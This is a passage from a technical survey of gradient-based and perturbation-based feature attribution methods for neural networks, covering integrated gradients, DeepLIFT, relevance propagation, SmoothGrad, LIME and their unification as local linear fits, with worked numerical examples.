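A classifier's raw scores, or logits, z1, ..., zn become probabilities through the softmax function, yc = exp(zc) / (exp(z1) + ... + exp(zn)). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of a probability with respect to any input value:

∂yc/∂x = yc × [ ∂zc/∂x − (y1·∂z1/∂x + ... + yn·∂zn/∂x) ]

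The bracket is the slope of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. A feature that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probability, however steeply it raises them. The slope of log yc is the bracket alone, without the factor yc. At a single input, probability and log-probability therefore give the same map up to a scale factor, as does the loss with its sign reversed. In preliminary tests, Lerma and Lucas saw hardly any difference between probability and log-probability for Grad-CAM, which takes its gradients at one input, but they did see a difference for a method that collects gradients along a path. The formula explains both results, because yc is constant at one input but varies along a path.

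A logit's gradient, by contrast, can change while the classifier's probabilities stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows this by adding the same function of the input to every logit. The softmax function cancels the addition, so the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss do not change, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of the added function. Take two classes with logits 5·A + B and 5·A, where A, B and C are input features. The first logit has slopes of 5, 1 and 0 with respect to A, B and C. Adding −5·A + 7·C to both logits changes these slopes to 0, 1 and 7, although the probabilities are the same as before and depend only on B. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied this kind of shift to an image network. It strongly distorted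 the heatmaps for the network's logits but did not change those for its probabilities.

Ordinary training does not insert such a function on purpose, and logit gradients usually look structured. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits can also serve as an implicit model of how images in each class are distributed, so a logit's gradient points towards images more typical of the class. They trained 18-layer networks on small photographs with an added objective that brings this implicit model closer to the real distribution. The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while pushing the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear saliency map may reflect what a class looks like more than how the network tells classes apart.

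The probability scale has its own drawbacks. When a two-class network favours one class by 10 logits, using probabilities shrinks every slope by a factor of about 22,000. This preserves the ranking within an image, apart from rounding, but makes comparisons between images less reliable. Redundant evidence also lowers the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, applied to the sum x1 + x2. Their method, DeepLIFT, gives x1 = 100 a contribution of 0.5 when x2 is 0 and 0.25 when x2 is also 100. Measured on the sum itself, x1 contributes 100 in both cases. In the backdoor benchmark, both gradient-based and path-based methods located the relevant regions better when they explained logits rather than probabilities.

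You can avoid the shift problem without compressing the scale by subtracting the average of all the logits, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for the weights of the last layer. Using the difference between the logits of two classes also works. In the example with A, B and C, this difference is B with or without the added function.

Even when the output is fixed as a probability or a loss, two functions with nearly the same values can have very different gradients. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x) to an output changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 10. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, would remove most of this ripple.

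### Saturation

A slope can also be zero where a feature matters. For example, f = min(1, x1 + x2) has zero slope in both features at (1, 1), although f rises from 0 at the zero baseline to 1 at that point. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes f. The network first computes h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and then returns 1 − h. The function max(0, t), called a ReLU, is the most common non-linear step in neural networks.

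At (1, 1) the sum is 2, past the point where the output levels off, so both partial derivatives are zero. The tangent plane therefore has an offset of 1 and weights of zero. Occlusion also gives both features zero, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. But removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) outputs 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 2, where its gradient is 0. That gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change in x, but it poorly explains why the output is 1 instead of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The gradient violates sensitivity in this example because it gives x a score of 0.

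### Integrated gradients

Like the tangent-plane approximation, integrated gradients multiplies the distance xi − bi by a slope, but it uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to x instead of the slope at x.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let F(α) be the model's output at the point b + α·(x − b), which moves from the baseline to the input as α runs from 0 to 1. Its derivative is the sum over all features of (xi − bi)·∂f/∂xi, evaluated at that point. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's score, so the scores sum to F(1) − F(0) = f(x) − f(b). The scores therefore form an additive explanation model with φ0 = f(b) that is exact for the empty mask and the full mask.

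For min(1, x1 + x2), both slopes are 1 until the line reaches (½, ½) and 0 after that. Each slope averages ½, so each feature scores ½. In the running example, the line is (4α, α, α) and the slopes along it are 1, 2α and 2α. All three average 1, and multiplying them by the distances gives scores of 4, 1 and 1.

In practice, the method adds up gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 percent, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores sum to f(x) − f(b). With their formula, ten points give 4, 1.1 and 1.1 for the running example, a total of 6.2 instead of 6. A single point gives 4, 2 and 2, because it uses only the gradient at x. Gradient × input is therefore integrated gradients with one step and a zero baseline.

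Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline and the path. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), the running example still has a baseline output of 0 and a total of 6. The scores are now 4, 0 and 2, because feature 2 doesn't change along the path. If we return to the original baseline but let x2 grow as α and x3 as α², the total is still 6, but features 2 and 3 get 2/3 and 4/3. A path that changes one feature at a time gives the scores in one row of the table of orders used to define the Shapley value.

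Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value, which averages over several paths, also treats them alike, so this result does not single out integrated gradients among all attribution methods. The two methods agree on the running example but not on min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives feature 1 the whole output of 1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

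The model's curvature limits how far any such method can depart from the tangent plane. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a sufficiently smooth model, every attribution that is complete, linear in the model and sensitive equals gradient × input plus a remainder, and that the remainder is zero for linear models. In the running example, the remainder is 0, −1 and −1. In the saturated example, it is the entire score, so the theorem offers little support for using gradient × input in the case that motivated integrated gradients.

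### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT computes a complete set of scores in one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input and records every neuron's value both times. At each non-linear step, it replaces the derivative with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios and the ordinary weights backwards through the network, as the chain rule does with derivatives. Finally, it multiplies each result by xi − ri, where r is the reference.

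In the saturated network, 1 − x1 − x2 falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, a change of −2. The ReLU's output h falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio of its output change to its input change is one half, although the derivative is zero. The two minus signs in the network cancel, and each feature scores one half, as with integrated gradients.

The agreement is exact here because the network has a single non-linear layer. The input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the ratio is the ReLU's average slope. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients, because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. Sarpong and Commey credit Ancona and colleagues with a proof that the two methods coincide for small changes of input, but Ancona and colleagues' 2017 paper reports only a high correlation in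 tests.

DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

At (3, 1), with a zero reference, both networks return 1. DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because the networks compute the same function and derivatives depend only on the function. Whether DeepLIFT's differing scores are a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the purpose is to explain how outputs relate to inputs, two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation.

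Products need a separate rule. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT splits a product's joint effect equally, which gives 4, 1 and 1 in the running example. Ancona and colleagues tested a version that uses ordinary derivatives for products, which would give 4, 2 and 2, a total of 8 instead of 6. They found that it failed on recurrent networks, which multiply signals in their gates.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

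Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced another backward procedure in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It assigns the prediction score to the output neuron as "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's contribution to its sum, which is the input's activation times the connecting weight. The relevance in every layer is intended to add up to the prediction score, a property that *What is relevant in a text document?* describes as a conservation principle.

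The most studied version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero. Its formula contains no derivatives, but on ReLU networks it equals gradient × input. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so each neuron's share is an activation times a weight, divided by the next neuron's activation. That divisor cancels with the same activation in the next layer's formula. Only the input value and the products of weights along active paths remain, and those products add up to the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, assuming that the denominators include the neurons' bias terms and that ε is negligible. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derive the same equivalence through Taylor expansions.

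Other versions use different rules. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that many modified backward passes, including relevance propagation, give explanations that do not depend on the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT was the exception. The finding presumably applies to rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately, since gradient × input does depend on the later layers.

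### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues write all of these methods, and occlusion, as the distance from a baseline multiplied by some kind of slope.

| Method | Slope that multiplies xi − bi | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slope at x, with b = 0 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Occlusion | Average slope while only feature i moves from bi to xi | 4, 2, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope while all features move together | 4, 1, 1 |
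| DeepLIFT | Chain rule with change in output over change in input at each non-linear step | 4, 1, 1 with the 2016 product rule |
| ε-LRP | Chain rule with output over input at each non-linear step, with b = 0 | No rule for products |

For a linear model, every slope in the table is the same constant, so with a zero baseline all five methods agree. In Ancona and colleagues' tests, a shallow network that classified film reviews was nearly linear, and the methods were equivalent on it.

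The results proved for non-linear networks are narrower. If all non-linear steps are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals gradient × input. If the network has no bias terms and each non-linear step maps 0 to 0, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference. The sigmoid fails this last condition because it maps 0 to one half. At an input of 0.01, its ratio of output to input is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. A few features can then receive most of the relevance, and ε-LRP did not produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids.

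In ReLU networks without bias terms, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as the other three methods. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the slopes stay the same all along the line from zero to x, and their average equals the slope at x. With a zero baseline, the differences between the four methods on ReLU networks therefore come from the bias terms.

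### Where the bias terms go

A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that for a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = w1·x1 + ... + wd·xd, with the slopes taken at x. Gradient × input is therefore complete for these networks, although Sarpong and Commey state that it is complete only for linear models. With biases βj, the formula gains a second sum:

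f(x) = (w1·x1 + ... + wd·xd) + (the sum over all neurons of βj·∂f/∂βj)

The first sum is gradient × input. The second is the offset φ0 of the tangent plane under a zero baseline, divided among the neurons.

The second sum can be large. At x = 11, the function max(0, x − 10) returns 1, but gradient × input gives x a score of 11 and leaves −10 for the bias. Just below x = 10, both terms are zero, so the score jumps by 10 as x crosses the threshold, while the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to argue for using a reference input. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 1 at x = 11, and the score grows continuously from zero as x passes 10.

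In the saturated network 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), both inputs have zero gradients at (1, 1), and the formula credits the whole output to the outer constant 1. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as a way to handle saturation without choosing a baseline. The terms correctly sum to the output, but both inputs get zero, so the result doesn't show which input features mattered.

### What one weight per feature cannot satisfy

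A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies one linear function in each. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two requirements for its saliency maps. *Weak dependence* means the map stays the same throughout a region. *Completeness*, in their loose sense, means the map and the input together determine f(x), or the maps of the input and a baseline determine the difference in output. They prove that no method that gives each feature a single score can satisfy both requirements for all piecewise-linear models.

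A linear function of d features has d weights and a constant, but a map has only d entries, so two different functions must share a map, which cannot determine the outputs of both. This argument requires the map to vary continuously with the model. Otherwise, a contrived rule could store two numbers in one entry by interleaving their digits, though no method in use does this. The conflict disappears for ReLU networks without biases. It also disappears when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

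Plain gradients have weak dependence but not completeness, and integrated gradients has completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the consequences with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1.

| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
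| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

The output is more sensitive to x1 at all three inputs, but integrated gradients ranks x2 first at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. It is less counter-intuitive if the goal is to explain the difference from the baseline, because x2 has the larger slope along two thirds of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5).

Srinivas and Fleuret propose keeping the d gradients and adding one term per bias, which satisfies both requirements but makes the explanation much longer. In image networks the bias terms have positions, so they can be added to a heatmap. To make the resulting map, FullGrad, they take absolute values, rescale each layer's contributions and add them to gradient × input. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the output of an ImageNet classifier changed least with FullGrad's ranking. When they removed the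 highest-ranked pixels of smaller photographs and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking. But in a test that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the map worked better without absolute values. The finished heatmap again has one number per pixel, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot satisfy both requirements.

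## Gradient methods as best linear fits near an input

A gradient describes f at a single point, and the additive definition does not require an explanation's weights to match f anywhere else. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proposed a stricter common form, in which an explanation is the linear model that best fits f over a specified neighbourhood of x. The paper shows that eight methods have this form, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

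### A loss between gradients

Han and colleagues call their framework local function approximation. It draws altered inputs u from a probability distribution around x, the neighbourhood, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, u) ],

where E is the average over the neighbourhood and ℓ is a loss. For the loss to be valid, its average must be zero exactly when g equals f throughout the neighbourhood. Squared error meets this condition, but Vu and Thai's recast objectives don't.

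For gradient methods, Han and colleagues use a gradient-matching loss:

ℓ(f, g, u) = |∇f(u) − ∇g(u)|²

Here ∇ stands for the list of partial derivatives, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. A linear model g(u) = w·u + c has the same gradient w everywhere. If u = x + e, where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, the average loss is E|∇f(x + e) − w|². Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

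w = E[ ∇f(x + e) ],

which is the SmoothGrad explanation. As σ shrinks to zero, the noisy copies close in on x and the average becomes the plain gradient ∇f(x), provided the gradient is continuous there.

For example, the function min(1, x1 + x2) is saturated at (1, 1), so both slopes there are zero. With noise of σ = 0.5, about 8 percent of the noisy copies of the input fall where x1 + x2 is below 1 and both slopes are 1, so SmoothGrad gives each feature a score of 0.08. With σ = 1, the score is 0.24. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. All of these scores are correct averages of the same slopes over different sets of inputs.

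Gradient matching cannot determine the offset c, because changing c does not change the gradient of g. Han and colleagues suggest setting c to f(0), which is right when f is linear. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 has slopes 1, 2 and 2 at x = (4, 1, 1). Since f(0) = 0, this offset makes g equal 8 at x, where f is 6.

Integrated gradients requires a different kind of noise, which multiplies each feature xi by a number αi. Here g is a linear function w·α of these multipliers. By the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to αi is xi·∂f/∂xi, so the best weight is xi times the average of ∂f/∂xi. If all the multipliers equal a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the altered inputs lie on the straight line from zero to x, and the weights are those of integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Narrowing the range to numbers just below 1 gives gradient × input.

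The multipliers applied to the features have to be equal. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3, and these scores add up to the output of 1. Independent multipliers would give each feature 1/4, for a total of only 3/4.

### The same answer from a regression

SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that an ordinary regression on the model's outputs converges to SmoothGrad's weights. Their method, C-LIME, is a simplified LIME for continuous features. It draws Gaussian samples around x, counts them equally, and fits a linear model to the raw feature values, without masks or a limit on the linear model's size.

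The proof rests on Stein's identity, a property of the Gaussian distribution. With one feature, let a be a sample with mean x and standard deviation σ, and let p be its density. Differentiating the density gives p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². Substituting this and then integrating by parts gives

E[(a − x)·f(a)] = −σ² ∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da = σ²·E[f′(a)].

The left-hand side is the covariance of a and f(a). The least-squares slope is this covariance divided by the variance σ², so it equals E[f′(a)], the average derivative. With several features and independent noise, the same calculation applies to each feature separately.

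Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if f jumps. If f is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, then at x = 0 with σ = 1 the regression slope is about 0.40, but SmoothGrad gives 0 because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. This function still satisfies their version of Stein's identity, which requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. The equivalence holds for ReLU networks, which are continuous, but not for decision trees.

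SmoothGrad and C-LIME also agree only in the limit of many samples. The sufficient sample size for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of features d, while the one for C-LIME has an additional factor of d. Far fewer samples were enough in experiments with small networks trained on simulated data, on the accounts of 10,503 Polish companies, and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. With σ = 1, the two explanations nearly coincided after about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

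The shared limit is also stable. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, moving x by a small distance changes the explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance. More noise therefore guarantees more stability, but it also averages over a wider region, so the explanation may describe x less well.

### Eight methods in one table

Han and colleagues distinguish the eight methods by how they alter the input and which loss they minimise. In this table, removed features are set to zero.

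| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as σ goes to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x times one number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x times one number between a and 1, as a goes to 1 | Gradient matching |
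| LIME | Masked x, with masks drawn from LIME's proximity kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Masked x, with masks drawn from the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one random feature removed | Squared error |

Occlusion fits the framework only loosely. Its loss compares g with the drop in output when a feature is removed, not with the output itself. Each weight is fitted to a single number, so the loss is always zero, even when f is far from linear. Fitting g to the outputs of f on inputs that keep only one feature would give different scores. In the running example, this fit gives 4, 0 and 0, while occlusion gives 4, 2 and 2.

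LIME's place in the table is also questionable. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same kind of input, and they state that LIME's use of a binary g for a continuous f "is not true function approximation". They count LIME as a proper instance only when f's own inputs are binary. The same objection applies to KernelSHAP and occlusion, and to integrated gradients and gradient × input, where g takes multipliers instead of feature values. We can remove the mismatch by treating the removal rule as part of the model, so that f(h_x(z)) and g(z) both take a mask. The fit is then true function approximation, but only on the inputs that the removal rule can produce.

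### What the stricter form excludes

DeepLIFT is one of the six methods in Lundberg and Lee's additive class, but it isn't a local function approximation. It can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, which a best fit can't do because it depends only on the outputs and slopes of f. Han and colleagues exclude layer-wise relevance propagation for the same reason, although its ε version equals gradient × input on ReLU networks and so appears in the table under that name.

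The signed gradient fits the framework, but saliency maps that show its absolute value do not. For f(x) = −x, the absolute gradient is 1, so the explanation describes a function that rises where f falls. This also excludes the heatmaps that Simonyan and colleagues made from the gradient.

Han and colleagues give a weaker reason for excluding Grad-CAM and FullGrad. They point out that these methods use gradients of logits, which can change while the class probabilities stay the same. But the plain gradient of a logit has the same problem, and it fits the framework whenever the analyst chooses the logit as f.

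The stricter form doesn't exclude every bad explanation, because it doesn't limit how far the neighbourhood extends. The arbitrary scores 1, 4 and −2, which fitted the masks of the running example badly, are the exact gradient of f at the point (4, −1, 2), so they fit perfectly in a neighbourhood concentrated there. However, no neighbourhood can give feature 1 a slope other than 1. Others can therefore check the claim that an explanation is a best local fit only if the neighbourhood is described.

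### Shrinking LIME's neighbourhood

As the neighbourhood shrinks, SmoothGrad approaches the gradient and LIME's exact, unpenalised fit approaches the occlusion scores. LIME's software, however, can return zero for every feature. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used it to explain a random forest trained on wine data. With a kernel width of σ = 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the sample weight fell on x itself and a single point cannot determine a slope. Raising σ from the default of 0.75 to 100 reordered the features.

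Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate in *GLIME* that, with LIME's default width for images, 0.25, a mask that removes one superpixel has a weight of e^−16, or about one ten-millionth. LIME's software also penalises the squared size of the scores. When the data have such small weights, this penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the scores towards zero.

Gaudel and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing samples close to x and counting them equally. For tables, their method, s-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the features, as C-LIME does, but keeps LIME's size limit. For images, it fades each superpixel towards black by a random fraction no larger than σ. Without the size limit, the weights approach a gradient as σ goes to zero. This is the plain gradient for tables, and for images it is the derivative with respect to the amount of fading, which equals gradient × input summed over the superpixel.

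A gradient is uninformative for a model that is constant between jumps, such as a decision tree or a random forest, because it is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and the input is x = 1. A linear regression on Gaussian samples centered at x gives a slope of 0.24 when their standard deviation σ is 1, but only 0.0005 when σ is 0.25, because almost no samples cross the jump. Gaudel and colleagues saw the same effect with a tree-based classifier of time series. For such models, they recommend a larger σ or a rule-based explanation.

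Another test of both methods used models whose important features were known. Recall in this table is the share of those features that each explanation included.

| Data | Model | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Compas | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Compas | Decision tree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The advantage appears for the smooth models but nearly vanishes for the trees. Even for a smooth model, the best width σ varied between inputs. On a deep network that classified light curves of stars, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs.

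### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery for choosing among methods. When f belongs to the class of simple models, a method passes if it returns f for at least one setting of its noise. For a linear model f(x) = w·x with continuous features, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and C-LIME pass because they return w. The other five methods fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by its feature value, wi·xi.

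This failure is mostly a difference in units. Setting feature i to zero in a linear model lowers the output by exactly wi·xi, so dividing by xi recovers the coefficient unless xi is zero. Han and colleagues accept that a small change to the loss would fix the problem. For integrated gradients, this means leaving out the multiplication by the input, but the resulting scores would no longer sum to f(x) − f(baseline).

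Mask-based methods can fail on periodic functions in a way that no rescaling can fix. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, a mask can produce only the inputs 0 and 1, and f is zero at both. Every mask-based method therefore gives the feature a score of zero, although the output rises to 1 between the two points.

Han and colleagues recommend methods with additive noise for continuous features and mask-based methods for yes-or-no features. They also allow the modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input for continuous features. For features with several discrete values, they find none of the eight methods suitable. They base this advice on whether a method can recover every linear model, which is a minimal test because a method can pass it and still describe a non-linear model badly.

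### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear explanation cannot match a non-linear model everywhere. Han and colleagues formalize this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. Then for every explanation g, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of x in which its largest loss is at least D.

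To prove this, let u* be the input where g fits f worst. The loss there is at least D, because g belongs to the simple class and D is the lowest worst-case loss in that class. Let the new neighbourhood be the line segment from x to u*. It contains u*, so the largest loss on it is at least D.

For f(x) = x² on inputs between −10 and 10, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 50, which is off by at most 50. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, and its error is (x − 1)². This error reaches 121 at x = −10, as expected from the theorem, but never exceeds 0.01 between 0.9 and 1.1.

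The theorem therefore guarantees failure somewhere, but not necessarily near x. The point u* can be at the far end of the input space, and the new neighbourhood counts as a neighbourhood of x only because the line starts at x. The guarantee also concerns the largest loss on that line, while the framework minimises an average. The theorem gives an analyst who cares only about inputs close to x no reason to distrust a gradient. It does rule out a best explanation for all purposes, because every linear model describes some inputs badly.

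How far a gradient can be trusted depends on the curvature of f. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of inputs more than the prediction at x already does. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if all we know about f is that it is differentiable. Such a function can have any given value and slope at x and still curve enough to reach any outputs at the sampled points, however close they are to x.

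Gradients become informative when we also know that the slopes and curvature of f are small. Suppose the slope at x is 3 and the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Raising the feature by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.3, give or take 0.01. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about the model's stability, which a saliency map alone does not provide.

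### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested their framework on two datasets. The first has 2,938 records of countries between 2000 and 2015, with 20 features used to predict life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features used to predict whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. They trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each dataset, and explained the predictions for 100 random test points.

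To check the equivalences, they computed seven of the methods twice, once with standard software and once by minimising the corresponding loss over 1,000 altered inputs. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient also gave similar scores to each other, and the other five methods resembled one another. This confirms that the algebra holds with a practical number of samples and about 20 features, but it does not test whether any of the explanations is useful.

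The next experiment applied the model-recovery test to the linear and logistic models. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the coefficients, while the other five methods recovered the coefficients multiplied by the inputs, as predicted.

The last experiment compared how well the methods identify unimportant features. Han and colleagues altered the k features that each method ranked lowest and measured the change in the prediction, which should be small if the ranking is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Tests that altered the highest-ranked features gave results consistent with these.

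They present this result as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it has a simpler cause, which is that each explanation does better on the test that matches its units. They found the same pattern for linear regression, where D is zero and the theorem therefore can't explain it. Take f = 3·x1 + x2 at (0.1, 0.9), a model that both the gradient and gradient × input describe perfectly. Setting x1 to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x2 to zero changes it by 0.9, so x2 matters more, as gradient × input indicates. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much through x1, as the gradient indicates.

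Other benchmarks may have the same bias. Nerini and colleagues' comparison of graph explainers tested node-feature attributions by replacing whole feature values, and gradient × input scored far higher than plain saliency. The test may explain part of that gap, since saliency measures the effect of small changes.

### Later unifications

GLIME, the framework of Tan and colleagues, covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and two variants of LIME. It uses squared error for all of them and varies only the samples and their weights. Stein's identity turns SmoothGrad into a regression, so GLIME needs no gradient-matching loss for it.

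Their main practical proposal is to build LIME's kernel into the sampling. They keep each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and count all samples equally, whereas LIME draws masks uniformly and gives most of them almost no weight. With unlimited samples, the two methods give the same explanation. On 100 ImageNet photographs with the default width of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from repeated runs of LIME had an overlap of only about 0.4 out of 1, even after 2,000 samples. The new version was stable after 200 to 400 samples.

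That stability may be less impressive than it looks. With σ = 0.25, the formula removes any given superpixel about once in nine million draws, so 2,000 samples of an image with 20 superpixels would almost certainly all be the unaltered image. If the tests followed the formula, the runs agreed because they all fitted the same uninformative data.

Tan and colleagues also sample without masks, by adding noise directly to the input. The resulting explanations matched the model best at distances from x larger than σ. This is expected because noise with standard deviation σ in each of d features has a typical length of σ·√d. For an image with 10,000 values and σ = 0.1, a typical sample is at a distance of 10 from x, so a small σ doesn't guarantee a small neighbourhood.

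*GRALIS* (2026) argues that earlier unifications show that certain methods can share a form, but not that they must. It proves that each feature's score must be a weighted integral with a unique representation. But this uniqueness holds within a space chosen separately for each method, so the theorem does not determine which neighbourhood an analyst should use.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that local function approximation extends beyond input features. They suggest that data attribution might approximate a model's parameters as a function of its training examples, and that component attribution might approximate its predictions as a function of its internal parts. The idea has some precedent, since a method called Datamodels already fits a linear function to masks over the training set, and another, COAR, does the same for model components.

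Even a perfect local fit can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with a signal s and an unrelated disturbance d. One sensor records x1 = s + d and another records x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. Its gradient assigns 1 to x1 and −1 to x2, although x2 alone reveals nothing about s. They call the score for x2 a false positive and propose a correction that uses the training data to reduce it to zero. The −1 still describes the model correctly, because raising x2 by one unit lowers the output by one.

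## What a sum of single-feature effects leaves out

A model such as x1 − x2 has no interactions between features, so one weight per feature describes it completely. When features interact, any such list of weights leaves something out. Expanding the model's masked outputs shows exactly what is missing.

### One term for each subset of features

Fix an input, a baseline and a removal rule, and let v(S) be the model's output when the mask keeps exactly the features in S. We can always write these outputs as a sum with one term per subset, a fact that *Faith-Shap* (2022) credits to Lloyd Shapley:

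v(z) = sum over all subsets S of a(S) × (the product of zi over the features in S)

A term adds a(S) when the mask keeps every member of S, and adds nothing otherwise. The coefficients follow from the outputs:

a(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For features 2 and 3, the coefficient is v(2, 3) − v(2) − v(3) + v(none), the amount the pair adds beyond the two features' separate effects. Mathematicians call the list of coefficients the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends.

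The running example f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (4, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, expands to 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3. An additive explanation model contains only a constant and single-feature terms, so it must drop 2·z2·z3 or divide it among features.

Shapley values divide each term equally among its members, because each member is the last one added in an equal share of the orderings. Feature i therefore gets a(S)/|S| from every subset S that contains it. Features 2 and 3 each get 1, but they would also get 1 if the masked outputs followed 4·z1 + z2 + z3. Keeping feature 2 alone gives 0 in the actual case and 1 in the alternative, but a reader cannot tell from the Shapley values which case applies.

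### The error of the best linear fit

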